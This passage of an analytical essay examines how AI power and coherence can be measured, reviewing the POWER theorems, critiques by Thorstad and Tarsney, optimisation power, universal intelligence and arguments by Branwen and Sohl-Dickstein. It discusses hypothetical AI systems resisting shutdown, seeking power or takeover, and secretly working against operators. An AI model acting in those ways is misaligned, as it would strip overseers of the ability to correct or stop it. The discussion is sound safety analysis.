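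Turner also used the ability to reach many goals as the basis for a safeguard. His method, attainable utility preservation, rewards an agent for doing its task and penalises it for changing its ability to do various other tasks. In small simulated worlds, agents did their tasks cautiously even when the other tasks were random, so this use of the idea, at least, didn't require knowing the right distribution of goals.

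### Which goals, and which states?

The choice of goals matters more when people use the theorems to predict what AI systems will do. If an agent's only possible goal is to be shut down, shutdown has the highest POWER of any state. Turner and colleagues can reply that for every distribution of goals that favours shutdown, at least as many rearranged versions do not. But they admit that this count gives every version equal weight, although some are more likely in practice, and designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

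Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, illustrates the problem with a man who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. If we shuffle the moral values of these four acts, harming her ranks best in three-quarters of the arrangements, but that is no reason to expect a man with even moderate morals to harm her. Thorstad says people want to know what AI systems will do given the choices their designers will actually make, and that they can't learn this by counting every possible reward function.

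The count also depends on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states and the corridor still has three rooms, the highest of the twelve rewards falls in Dreamland in 75% of arrangements. Most agents would then go to Dreamland, by the same reasoning that predicted they would resist shutdown.

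Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two unattractive replies. They can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them similarly, but then counting states no longer predicts behaviour. Or they can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then there is an easy way to make those agents harmless.

The concession in the second reply is smaller than it seems, because Dreamland would have to offer a larger set of futures than the whole outside world. The first reply is probably right about most real goals, and it shows which assumption the argument needs. A system will tend to avoid shutdown if its goals distinguish between things it could do while running but not between different ways of being switched off. This seems a modest assumption about the goals of a system trained to carry out tasks in the world, but the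 theorems do not establish it.

### Useful power and tempting power

Thorstad also separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that many agents would pursue it. He has no doubt that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe must also show that AI systems would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The theorems concern shutdown and keeping options open, and do not cover how much harm to others an agent would accept in exchange for power.

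Thorstad also finds it odd to imagine an AI clever enough to overpower humanity and then model it with tools too simple to represent reasons against doing so. Turner's dissertation partly answers this by noting that an AI system might understand what people wanted and still not do it, because its choices depended on a different objective. In a scenario Turner takes from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine turns the planet into computers to improve its chance of proving a mathematical conjecture. Thorstad accepts that a system's motives could be deficient in this way but asks for a separate argument that they would be. That seems fair, and the argument would have to draw on how trained systems behave.

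### Why no ranking covers every choice

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for a version of instrumental convergence that assumes less about goals and environments. His agent faces a finite series of choices and chance events and cares only about the final outcome. It chooses whatever gives it the highest expected utility, which is the average of its scores for the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. One position gives the agent more power than another if the agent can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the outcomes from there.

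In the simplest case, an agent chooses between two positions, and from the first it could bring about everything it could from the second, and more. Tarsney proves that the agent is then more likely than not to choose the first, even if we know nothing about its goals except that it has some. Survival usually fits this description, with some idealisation, because a living agent could do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died. Free information also fits, because the agent can ignore it.

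Few real choices are like this, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

An agent that would be happy with any outcome except one should prefer A, where it can be certain of avoiding that outcome, to B, where it would still happen one time in six. But an agent that wants one particular outcome and is indifferent between the rest should prefer B, where it gets that outcome half the time, compared with a third of the time in A. Which position an unknown agent is more likely to choose therefore depends on whether such agents tend to be easy or hard to please. If the value of each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, the two positions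 have the same average value, 0.6.

Tarsney uses an example of this type to prove that no ranking of all possible positions can predict, for every pair, which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. POWER gives every state a number, but only after someone has chosen a distribution of goals, and a different distribution can reverse the order of the states. Dahl raised a less precise form of this problem when he questioned whether power over an examination and power over parked cars belong on one scale.

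Total power is an exception, because an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would do at least as well as it could in any other position, whatever it wanted. Nearly total power would be nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most informative about AI systems with a good chance of gaining something close to complete control. It is much less informative about systems in a world like the present one, where seeking power is risky and often requires an agent to give up other things it wants. He adds that exact probabilities may matter little for safety, because a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power would be alarming enough.

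One agent's power does not always reduce another's. In Tarsney's example, some friends are ordering a pizza together, and each is so deferential that he will accept any toppings another suggests. Each of them therefore has total power over the pizza. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, each would have power only to the extent that the others could not stop him. The basic form of POWER treats other agents as part of the environment, so analyzing how a conflict affects both sides requires a version with several agents.

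### Plans that survive surprises

Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, propose measuring power by how well an agent's plans stand up to surprises. For example, suppose two people are taking a bus to the airport, and only one has money for a taxi if the bus breaks down. She is more powerful because she can still reach her goal when something goes wrong. If the bus breaks down 10% of the time and a taxi comes 90% of the time when she needs one, she gets to the airport 99% of the time, compared with 90% for the other traveller. Chess players similarly try to control the centre early because it will help them whatever their opponent does later.

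Carlsmith's definition and POWER consider many possible goals in the same environment. Levinstein and Rushing instead keep the agent's actual goal fixed and vary the circumstances it might face. They expect any capable AI system with a distant goal to want to be able to reach that goal across many such circumstances. They are much less certain that it would also want control over the resources that people depend on. A mathematician would cross the street for ten million dollars but might not devote years to getting rich, and many people would refuse to be president of the United States. An AI system without a body might prefer to trade with humans who have one. But it might try to take control if people threatened its survival or if it needed large amounts of a material that they needed too. Levinstein and Rushing personally estimated a 25% chance that an advanced system would seek power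 in a way that threatened humanity's existence.

Robustness has two advantages for comparing AI systems with humans. It accounts for skill, since having a car doesn't make a person's plans more reliable if they can't drive. It also counts an opponent's moves among the things that could make a plan fail. But it makes agents with easy goals look powerful. A man who wants a sandwich and has the ingredients at home would score higher than a general in the middle of a war, though the general could do far more harm.

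### The winning lottery ticket

Like empowerment, POWER measures what an agent could achieve in principle, since V*(s) is the value of the best policy whether or not the agent could find it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this leads to strange results. For example, some policy would have a reader of their paper buy the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. They therefore define a second version of POWER, which replaces the best policy with the one the agent would follow for each goal. Under this version, a state with a few obvious options can rank above one with more options that the agent is unlikely to discover.

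## Power measured by results

In reply to Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 post, the AI safety researcher Lauro Langosco pointed out that people have built roads and helicopters despite all their inconsistency. Roads and helicopters would hardly arise unless someone was trying to build them, so they show that humans influence their environment far more than other animals do. Langosco suggested asking how much influence a system exerts instead of how coherent it is, because a system that is good enough at achieving outcomes is dangerous even if it is incoherent. Langosco's proposal is a realised measure, whereas empowerment and the basic form of POWER are potential measures.

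### Optimisation power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had already put a similar idea into numbers in 2008, in *Measuring Optimization Power*. *Optimisation power* is how improbable an outcome as good as the one obtained would have been without the agent, in bits:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome ranked at least as high as x, without the agent)

Here x is the outcome the agent obtained, and outcomes are ranked by the agent's own preferences. If all outcomes would be equally likely without the agent, P is the share of them that are at least as good as x. The best of 1,024 outcomes therefore carries 10 bits. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Matt MacDermott give the example of the second-best of eight outcomes, which carries two bits because two of the eight are at least that good. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable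 when P is very small. Yudkowsky notes that someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can predict that they will arrive, even though he can't predict any of the turns. If a driver who turned at random would get there in time on only one trip in a thousand, the friend's driving amounts to about 10 bits.

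### Whose ranking?

The measure requires us to know what the agent wants. Suppose a coin produces a random-looking sequence of heads and tails over 30 flips. Someone could claim that a hidden mind wanted exactly that sequence, and the mind would then score 30 bits. Yudkowsky answers that we should assume a mind only if doing so shortens the total description of what happens. Here it doesn't, because stating the mind's wish takes as many bits as stating the sequence. We also don't need to say that a coin wants to land heads if it always does, since "it always lands heads" predicts just as much.

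Using the agent's own ranking of outcomes leaves out most accidents. The people in Branwen's bleach example have no preferences about amoebae, so killing the amoebae adds nothing to the score. One could instead rank outcomes by how bad they are for the amoebae, and ask how likely a loss at least that severe would have been without the bleach. The arithmetic works equally well with this ranking, which seems better suited to questions about harm.

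But bits do not measure how much is at stake, whichever ranking we use. Yudkowsky imagines a switch with two equally likely positions, one that saves the world and one that destroys it. Setting it to save the world takes one bit. A child who sorts a shuffled pack of 52 cards into one particular order scores about 226 bits.

### The world without the agent

Counting outcomes equally makes the score depend on how finely we divide them. Suppose some workers build a road across a field. If the only possible outcomes are "road" and "no road", the workers score one bit. If we split "no road" into a million arrangements of the same stones, the workers score about 20 bits.

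Yudkowsky allowed for unequal weights on outcomes, and Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott build this into their definition with a *default distribution*, the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. The chance that no road would have appeared by default then doesn't depend on how many arrangements of stones we list.

Someone still has to choose the default. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the default has to reflect the agent's surroundings. The commenter thought finding the right default was basically the whole problem, because it requires already knowing which results are hard to bring about.

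The answer also depends on how much we remove from the world. Yudkowsky compares the actual world with one in which nothing is optimising, where a bridge would practically never appear. If we remove only the chief engineer, her deputy might build much the same bridge, in which case her score would be close to zero. Removing everybody suits Langosco's point about humanity as a whole. Removing one agent is closer to Dahl's definition of power, and seems the right comparison for asking what a single AI system adds to a world that already contains many others.

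A good result may be luck. A gambler who wins ten fair coin tosses in a row scores 10 bits without influencing the coin. Yudkowsky suggested scoring the plan instead of the outcome, by how improbable it would be to pick a plan with such good expected results. Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott average the score over all the outcomes that an action might lead to. This reduces the effect of luck, but doing nothing still scores above zero. With eight equally likely outcomes, an agent that changes nothing averages about 1.09 bits, because the best outcome scores three bits and no outcome scores below zero.

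### Skill and wealth

One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* asked how optimization power differed from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with the number of bits. He defined it as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which also depends on the resources an agent uses and how many kinds of problem it can handle.

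This objection matters less for power than for intelligence. A rich man who knows nothing about building can still get a house by hiring people who do. If an AI system causes harm by running on a million processors, its inefficiency doesn't lessen the harm. Correcting for resources mainly helps predict what the same agent would do with more or fewer of them.

Other commenters complained that the score ignores how many attempts an agent makes. A program that tried every possibility in turn would eventually get the highest possible score, although it might take longer than the age of the universe. Comparing agents' power therefore requires a time limit.

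It can also be unclear how many times to count the same achievement. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers wrote it once, but it has to find good moves in every game. The total number of bits keeps growing if we add up the bits from each game, but stays the same if we count only the programmers' work.

### Attempts at repair

Optimisation power depends only on how the outcomes are ranked, not on how much better one is than another. Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott constructed an example to show that this can be badly misleading. Three outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4 to an agent, and each is equally likely by default. One agent always gets 3, while another gets 4 half the time and 0 the other half.

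| Agent | Average value obtained | Average optimisation power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2.33 | 0.72 |
| Always gets second best | 3 | 0.58 |
| Gets best or worst, half the time each | 2 | 0.79 |

The scores rank the three agents in exactly the wrong order. The erratic agent does worse than doing nothing, but it gets the highest score because its successes are worth more bits than the steady agent's reliable second place.

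In 2012, Alex Altair suggested measuring how fast the average value rises relative to its current size. Adapted to this example, his proposal ranks the two agents correctly. The steady agent scores 0.29, because it raises the average value by 29%, and the erratic agent gets a negative score. However, only differences in value matter to an agent's choices, so adding 10 to the value of every outcome should not change the scores, but it cuts the steady agent's score to 0.05.

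Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott tried measuring every value relative to the worst outcome and calculating what share of the average value by default came from outcomes at least as good as the one obtained. Adding 10 to every value then doesn't change the score. They rejected this version because the score is too sensitive to the worst outcome, even if that outcome could never happen. In the example, getting second best scores zero bits, and adding an impossible outcome worth minus a million raises the score to 0.58. They also considered a proposal by John Wentworth that converts average value into bits, but doubling all the values then doubles the number of bits, even though the agent's preferences stay the same.

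They then listed the properties a good measure should have. It should change smoothly with the probabilities and values, and stay the same if we multiply all values by a positive number or add a constant. It should be zero when the average value is unchanged, and higher when the average value is higher. The score for a mixture of two actions should be the average of their scores. They proved that any measure with all these properties is the average value, with some choice of scale and zero point. Such a measure adds little to what we already knew from the values, though that doesn't make it wrong.

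Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up the last requirement. His measure is the size of the smallest change to the default probabilities that would produce an average result at least as good as the agent's. An agent doesn't score higher for disturbing the world more than the result required, and the measure ranks the three agents in the table correctly. But its scores are odd when an agent is very reliable. If an agent tries to turn on a lamp that would otherwise be on half the time, the formula as Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott wrote it gives 0.74 bits for succeeding 90% of the time, 2.33 bits for 99%, and infinity for certain success. Swapping the two sets of probabilities in their formula would give certain success one bit, which seems more sensible.

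A commenter questioned whether a better result should always count as more optimisation. Someone who wants money could take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. The robbery might be harder even if the job pays more. One could reply that only useful achievements deserve credit, but the ability to commit robberies matters when judging danger, even if the robber would have earned more at work.

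### Universal intelligence

Optimisation power scores one result in one setting, whereas Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2006 that averages results over every setting a computer could simulate. They called it *universal intelligence*:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The agent is π, and the sum runs over all computable environments μ. Each environment gives the agent observations and rewards, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment on a chosen reference computer. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

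For example, suppose there were only three environments:

| Shortest program | Weight | Reward of agent A | Reward of agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.8 | 1 |

Agent A scores 0.31 and agent B scores 0.28, although B does better in two of the three environments.

Nobody can calculate the real score exactly. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for an environment, one would have to check every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them all. There are also infinitely many environments. Researchers can only approximate the score by testing an agent on a sample of them.

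The score also depends on the reference computer. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless one restricts which reference computers are allowed. Suppose the computer has the third environment built in, so a one-bit program can run it. That environment's weight rises from 1/32 to 1/2, and agent B now leads by 0.75 to 0.69. Hibbard also adapted the measure to machines with a finite number of internal states and proved a "no free lunch" result for it. Such results show that no agent does better than any other on average if every possible problem counts equally. Ranking agents therefore requires giving some environments more weight than others, much as POWER depends on which goals we consider likely.

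Universal intelligence measures the results an agent achieves, since the agent earns only the rewards that its actual choices bring. But it leaves out the agent's position in the real world, so a woman would have the same score in a prison cell as in a president's office. It is closer to a very general measure of capability than to a measure of power over any particular environment.

### Resources and results between states

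Countries have competed long enough to leave a record of both their resources and their results. Scholars often estimate a country's power from its population or its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year. Predictions based on these estimates have failed so often that in 1979 the political scientist David Baldwin proposed calling the problem "the paradox of unrealized power". He asked how weak countries influence strong ones, and how the greatest power in the world could lose to a far weaker opponent.

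A powerful state can lose a contest because it used its resources badly, but it can also lose without making any mistakes, because it lacked the resources that the contest required. Baldwin thought that any claim about power must first specify who is influencing whom, and with respect to what. He cited the economist Frank Knight, who had argued that something is a resource only because of what people can use it for. Nuclear submarines, for instance, are little help in persuading another country to buy more cheese. Baldwin also stressed that politics has no counterpart to money, which people can exchange for almost anything. If an AI system failed to get its way against people, the failure alone would not show whether it had acted incoherently or had lacked the right resources.

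Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, argued that the usual estimates of a country's power are wrong because they count its assets without subtracting its liabilities. A contributor to ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a discussion of Beckley's book on American power, explains that GDP does not deduct what a country pays to police, protect and provide services for its people. In Beckley's view, GDP therefore overestimates the power of poor, populous countries such as China and India.

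Suppose one country has a billion people who each produce $2,000 a year, and another has 50 million who each produce $40,000. Both have a GDP of $2 trillion. If feeding, policing and protecting each person costs $1,500 a year, the large country has $0.5 trillion left and the small one has $1.925 trillion, nearly four times as much.

Such costs are hard to add up for real countries, so Beckley used GDP multiplied by GDP per person as a rough substitute. In this example, the substitute makes the small country 20 times as powerful, which greatly exaggerates its advantage. Beckley compared how well gross and net measures predicted the winners of disputes and wars, and concluded that net measures were better. Even net resources are only a guide to what a country could do, because two countries with the same surplus may have generals of very different ability.

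The same subtraction makes sense for an AI system. The computing power it needs to keep running is not available for a contest with people, and neither are the resources it needs to protect its hardware from them.

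## Whether a measure of power already counts incoherence

Incoherence looks like one more cost to subtract from an agent's power, like the cost of feeding a population or guarding a data centre. Branwen's objection was that an estimate of power may already include it. His argument has three steps:

1. Any usable estimate of an agent's power comes from what the agent achieves, so it already reflects the agent's difficulty in being coherent.
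2. To leave incoherence out, someone would have to invent a perfectly coherent version of the agent and run it.
3. If anyone could do that, the agent would have a strong reason to replace itself with that version.

Branwen concluded that people claim almost nothing when they say lower coherence makes AI a little less dangerous than its power implies, because existing measurements and extrapolations may already include the effect of lower coherence.

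### Which measures leave incoherence out

Branwen's opening claim is too general, because only realised measures of power count an agent's incoherence. Empowerment is a potential measure, so the confused agent with the red and green buttons still has one full bit of it, however often it presses the wrong button.

| Measure | What it uses | Does it count incoherence? |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | The effects of every available action | No |
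| POWER, basic version | The best policy for each goal | No |
| POWER, second version | The policy the agent would follow for each goal | Yes |
| Effective empowerment | Recorded actions and what followed | Partly, but erratic behaviour can raise the score |
| Optimisation power | The outcome the agent obtained | Yes, given a ranking of outcomes |
| Universal intelligence | Rewards earned in many environments | Yes |
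| A country's GDP | What the country produces in a year | Yes for producing wealth, no for using it |

GDP counts some of a country's incoherence but not all of it. If the country's ministries work against each other, it will probably produce less, which lowers its GDP. But GDP will not reflect its generals then sending the army in two directions at once.

Measuring optimisation power requires a ranking of outcomes, and an incoherent agent may not have a stable one. A gardener who keeps digging up her beans to plant onions, and her onions to plant beans, will score badly whichever crop we rank by. But she may score highly if we rank outcomes by damage to the soil, because all that digging damages it. Realised measures therefore account for incoherence only as far as it affects the results they rank.

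Most estimates of what AI systems can do are based on their performance. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* found it hard to see how agents could be getting less coherent while the industry was competing to raise this number. Agents could be getting less coherent in some senses of the word, but a model that loses track of what it is doing halfway through a long job usually fails the job. METR's figure therefore already counts that kind of incoherence, and Branwen is right about estimates like this one.

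### Running the coherent version

At least in a small world, one can leave incoherence out of a measure of power without building a perfectly coherent agent. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm requires a description of what each action does, but it doesn't run the agent. In the maze, counting cells is enough. Branwen's point is stronger in the real world, where nobody can list all the actions open to an AI system or work out the best sequence of them.

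Running an inconsistent model repeatedly can sometimes roughly substitute for making it more consistent. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on 30% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. Ten attempts will include at least one correct answer 97% of the time, and a checker that can recognise correct answers can pick it out. This works only for problems whose answers are easy to check, and it doesn't fix mistakes that the model makes every time.

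An ideal chooser also has knowledge and skill that a coherent version of the same agent may lack. Suppose the gardener who harvests 80 kilograms from a plot that could yield 200 stopped digging up her own seedlings, but learned nothing new about gardening. She might then harvest 110. She therefore loses 30 kilograms to incoherence and the other 90 to ignorance and lack of skill. A measure of potential leaves out both losses, so someone who started from 200 and corrected only for incoherence would still overestimate her harvest by 90 kilograms.

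Branwen suggested that people might be millions of times less coherent than amoebae if we judged both by *regret*, the gap between the reward an agent could have obtained and the reward it did obtain. The gardener's regret is 120 kilograms. A man who grows 1.8 kilograms of herbs in a window box that could have produced 2 has a regret of 0.2 kilograms. Her regret is 600 times his, even though she harvests 44 times as much. Branwen noted that regret tends to grow with the number of actions available to an agent and how long it acts, so an agent with many options can have enormous regret simply because more reward was available to it.

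### Reasons to become more coherent

Sohl-Dickstein raised the possibility that sufficiently intelligent entities would examine their own behaviour and make it more coherent. He thought people might be doing this when they form organisations with a mission. He would treat intelligence and coherence rising together as a warning sign, and proposed watching for it. One commenter on his post added that becoming more coherent should be easier for an AI system than for a person, because engineers built the system and its parts are easier to change than those of an evolved brain.

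But becoming more coherent takes effort that an agent could use for something else. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* pointed out that an agent might do better to pursue its aims with its existing, somewhat incoherent structure. Suppose an agent works at 30% of its potential, and 20 days of reorganising itself would raise this to 60%. Over T days, it achieves 0.3T if it starts work at once and 0.6(T − 20) if it reorganises first. Reorganising achieves more only if T is more than 40 days. The commenter therefore expected agents with very ambitious or unlimited goals to put more effort into becoming coherent at the start.

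An agent with a reason to become coherent may also fail to do so. The same commenter described a person who keeps making and abandoning the same commitment, despite clear evidence that this approach doesn't work. An agent with conflicting goals would have to decide which to give up, and it might be as inconsistent about that decision as about anything else.

Branwen's final step is therefore a reasonable guess about ambitious agents with plenty of time, but it doesn't hold for every agent. Where it does hold, measures of potential become more relevant to forecasting. If an AI system performs badly mainly because it is incoherent, and it or its developers can fix that, it may improve quickly without new hardware.

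### The product formula

Sohl-Dickstein's own rule for combining the two quantities was approximately

effective capability = total capability × fraction applied coherently

Another commenter on his post proposed nearly the same measure, intelligence times coherence, and called it the "general competence factor". The commenter thought the classic arguments about AI risk would survive Sohl-Dickstein's objection if this factor replaced "intelligence" throughout, because developers train systems to do useful work, which selects for the factor and not for intelligence alone. A system too incoherent to take over the world would also have trouble competing in the marketplace. This seems right about the direction of training, but it doesn't show how high the factor will get.

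Write C for total capability and f for the coherent fraction, with 1 for an earlier system and 2 for a later one. The later system is more effective if

C₂f₂ > C₁f₁, which is the same as f₂/f₁ > C₁/C₂

If capability grows by a factor of k, effectiveness rises as long as the coherent fraction stays above 1/k of its old value. Suppose capability grows from 10 to 100 while the coherent fraction falls from 0.9 to 0.3. Effectiveness rises from 9 to 30, and it would have risen with any fraction above 0.09. If another tenfold increase in capability again cut the fraction to a third, effectiveness would reach 1,000 × 0.1, or 100. This could continue indefinitely, with each system less coherent and more effective than the last. But if each tenfold increase in capability cut the fraction to a twentieth of its previous value, effectiveness would halve every time.

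Sohl-Dickstein's survey could not distinguish between these cases. Five people ranked 60 entities by intelligence and six ranked them by coherence. A ranking shows which of two entities is more intelligent but not how many times more, and the condition above depends on those ratios. Sohl-Dickstein recommended settling the matter by measuring effective capability in experiments. That is sensible, but anyone who has measured a system's effective capability no longer needs the formula to calculate it.

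Error-incoherence, which Hägele and colleagues measured, is a share of a model's errors, not of its capability, so it cannot be used as the missing fraction. A nearly faultless model would have an error-incoherence of 100% if its few remaining errors were all inconsistent. Treating this as a coherent fraction of zero would wrongly imply that the model is completely ineffective.

The formula also leaves out the effects of capability that an agent applies incoherently. In the example, the later system applies 30 of its 100 units coherently, but the other 70 may still have effects. A crew that digs trenches for drains and then fills them in again makes no progress on the drains but still ruins the lawn. The product is therefore a reasonable guide to how well an agent will achieve its own goals, but a much worse guide to how much it will disturb everyone else.

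### More doors and worse choices

The hall of doors gives a more exact version of the same trade-off. An ideal chooser there expects a reward of 0.75 with three doors and 0.9 with nine. Now suppose an agent with nine doors finds the best room with probability q and otherwise picks any of the nine at random, which gives 0.5 on average. It expects

0.9q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.4q

The agent with nine doors beats the ideal chooser with three doors only if q is greater than 0.625. The basic version of POWER ranks the agent with nine doors higher whatever the value of q, so it puts the actual results in the wrong order whenever q is below 0.625. The second version gives that agent 0.5 + 0.4q and needs no further correction.

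Adding doors helps the careless agent only up to a point. With 99 doors, it needs a q above 0.51 to overtake the ideal chooser with three, and with a q below 0.5 it cannot do so with any number of doors. Under the product formula, enough extra capability can make up for any coherent fraction above zero. The results differ because rewards in the hall cannot exceed 1, which limits how much a careless agent can gain from more options. A contest over a limited prize may be more like the hall than like the formula.

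How much power an agent loses depends on the type of mistakes it makes as well as how often it makes them. An agent that always takes the second best of nine rooms has a q of zero, but it expects 0.8 and still beats the ideal chooser with three doors. If its mistakes always led to the worst room instead, it would expect 0.1 + 0.8q, and q would have to exceed 0.81 for it to beat that chooser.

One commenter on Sohl-Dickstein's post suggested that having more options might itself make intelligent agents look incoherent. As an agent's options increase, choosing the right one gets harder, so its best possible result would improve faster than its typical result. The commenter's example was a person who leaves a window open on a cold day with the heater running. A thermostat that runs the heater under the same open window doesn't look incoherent, because it can't close windows. If this is right,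 some of the apparent decline in coherence is a side effect of gaining power, and it would be odd to treat it as evidence that the agent has less power.

### Relative and absolute coherence

The coherent fraction corresponds to relative coherence, the share of an agent's potential that isn't wasted, while absolute coherence is the total amount that isn't wasted. Suppose a workshop of ten people makes 90 chairs a week out of a possible 100, and a factory makes 40,000 out of a possible 100,000. The workshop has more relative coherence, at 0.9 compared with 0.4. But the factory has more absolute coherence, so only the factory could supply chairs for every school in the country by September.

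The commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* who proposed these terms gave the example of someone who reads a mathematics textbook quickly and can now solve its exercises, but doesn't see how the new theorems relate to anything else. The reader has become better at mathematics but less coherent in the relative sense. A second commenter replied that this incoherence is mild because the new knowledge doesn't damage the old, unlike repeatedly making and breaking a commitment, where one action undoes another.

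This distinction matters for the product formula. Suppose the reader had 100 units of capability and used 90 of them, and the textbook adds another 100, of which only 5 are useful so far. The coherent fraction falls from 0.9 to about 0.48, but effectiveness rises from 90 to 95. However far the fraction falls, effectiveness can fall only if the new abilities interfere with the old ones or use up resources they needed. Evidence that incoherence will make AI systems weaker as they become more capable would therefore have to show this kind of interference, not just a low score for relative coherence.

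The commenter who proposed the terms also imagined an early civilisation of orcas, which would be much safer living beside a nematode worm than beside a human, even though the worm may have more relative coherence. The second commenter wondered whether small gains in intelligence might generally make up for large losses of coherence, but acknowledged having no evidence for this hypothesis. The chairs and the orcas show that this can happen, but how often it does is an empirical question.

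### Carrying out a plan

Some kinds of power need a minimum of coherence however capable the agent is. In an essay on when AI systems would try to seize power, Carlsmith lists "adequate execution coherence" among the conditions. The system must behave consistently enough to carry out the plan it chose, without abandoning or undermining it for other priorities. Humans often fail to do this, for instance when someone decides to go to the gym every day and then doesn't. Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents already meet the condition, at least weakly, and notes that developers could reduce the risk by changing how coherent a system is.

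How consistent an agent needs to be depends on how a lapse affects its plan. Suppose a plan takes 50 days of work, and each day the agent either does the work or gets distracted. The table compares an agent that does the work 90% of the time with one that does it 99% of the time.

| Effect of one distracted day | 90% reliable | 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| The plan takes a day longer | Finishes in 56 days on average | Finishes in 51 days on average |
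| The agent must start again | Finishes in 1,930 days on average | Finishes in 65 days on average |
| The plan fails for good | 0.5% chance of finishing | 61% chance of finishing |

Someone who misses the gym one day in ten still gets fit, because one missed day makes little difference. An AI system that is secretly working against its operators may be closer to the bottom row, since one careless act could expose it and lead the operators to shut it down. Incoherence then protects people more than the product formula would suggest. It protects them much less if the system can try again after being caught, or if people don't notice the lapse. A harmful act that takes a single step, such as pouring bleach down a drain, needs hardly any coherence.

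*Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argues that an agent needs to be only somewhat coherent to pursue useful intermediate goals. It gives the example of the US Congress, which Sohl-Dickstein's raters placed among the least coherent organisations, and predicts that Congress would still pursue such goals effectively if given nearly unlimited power. That seems likely, but Congress starts with the power in this example, so it doesn't show that an equally incoherent AI system could acquire that power by carrying out a long plan while people tried to stop it.

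### When to correct for incoherence

An estimate of power based on an agent's resources or options needs a separate correction for incoherence. If someone judges an AI system by how many processors it runs on, how many copies of it exist or which accounts it can open, the estimate doesn't reflect how well the system uses them. The same applies to arguments that a very intelligent machine will therefore be extremely effective at whatever it pursues. Sohl-Dickstein was criticising an argument of this type, and his objection to it is fair. The correction should also cover ignorance and lack of skill, which may reduce the system's effectiveness more than incoherence does.

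When an estimate is based on results, applying the same correction counts incoherence twice. If a system broke into 30 of 100 test networks, incoherence already accounts for some of the 70 failures, so there is no reason to reduce the 30. The same is true of forecasts that extend a trend in results. In the earlier example, effectiveness rose from 9 to 30 and then to 100, and the 100 already assumes that the coherent fraction has dropped to 0.1. Multiplying by 0.1 again would give 10, which is less than the previous system achieved. A further discount makes sense only if there is reason to expect coherence to fall faster than before.

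Results from one kind of task may still need correcting before they are applied to another. A model that completes 90% of one-day tasks might finish a 50-day plan almost every time or almost never, depending on how its failures affect the rest of the plan. Its score on one-day tasks already includes the effect of incoherence that appears within a day, but incoherence that appears only over weeks needs a separate estimate, best obtained from a test on longer tasks.

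A comparison between AI systems and humans has to measure both sides the same way. Suppose an AI system has a potential of 100 and applies 30% of it, while the people opposing it have a potential of 60 and apply 40%. The AI system's effective strength is 30 and theirs is 24. If we correct only the AI system's figure for incoherence, we compare 30 with 60, and the people appear twice as strong when they are actually weaker.

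## What experiments show about coherence in more capable AI systems

If coherence fell fast enough as capability grew, AI systems could become less effective even as their abilities improved. Several groups have looked for signs of this, but their results differ because they used "coherence" to mean different things.

### The 2023 survey

Sohl-Dickstein ran his survey with 14 scientists he knew. All had or were pursuing a PhD, and all had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them chose the 60 entities. One listed machine-learning models, one non-human organisms, one well-known people, and one institutions such as companies and governments. Five people, including one who had written a list, ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of these 11 knew the hypothesis, and each started from a randomly ordered list.

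Sohl-Dickstein averaged the rankings and found the same pattern in living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models. The higher some raters ranked something for intelligence, the lower other raters ranked it for coherence. But raters considered machine-learning models far less coherent than living creatures judged equally intelligent.

Raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that the trend was larger than the statistical uncertainty in the average ranks. But the prompt explained coherence in three ways that can conflict, so raters may have been answering different questions, which would make the averages hard to interpret. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and accepted that people might rate crows as less coherent than sea anemones because they understand less of what crows do.

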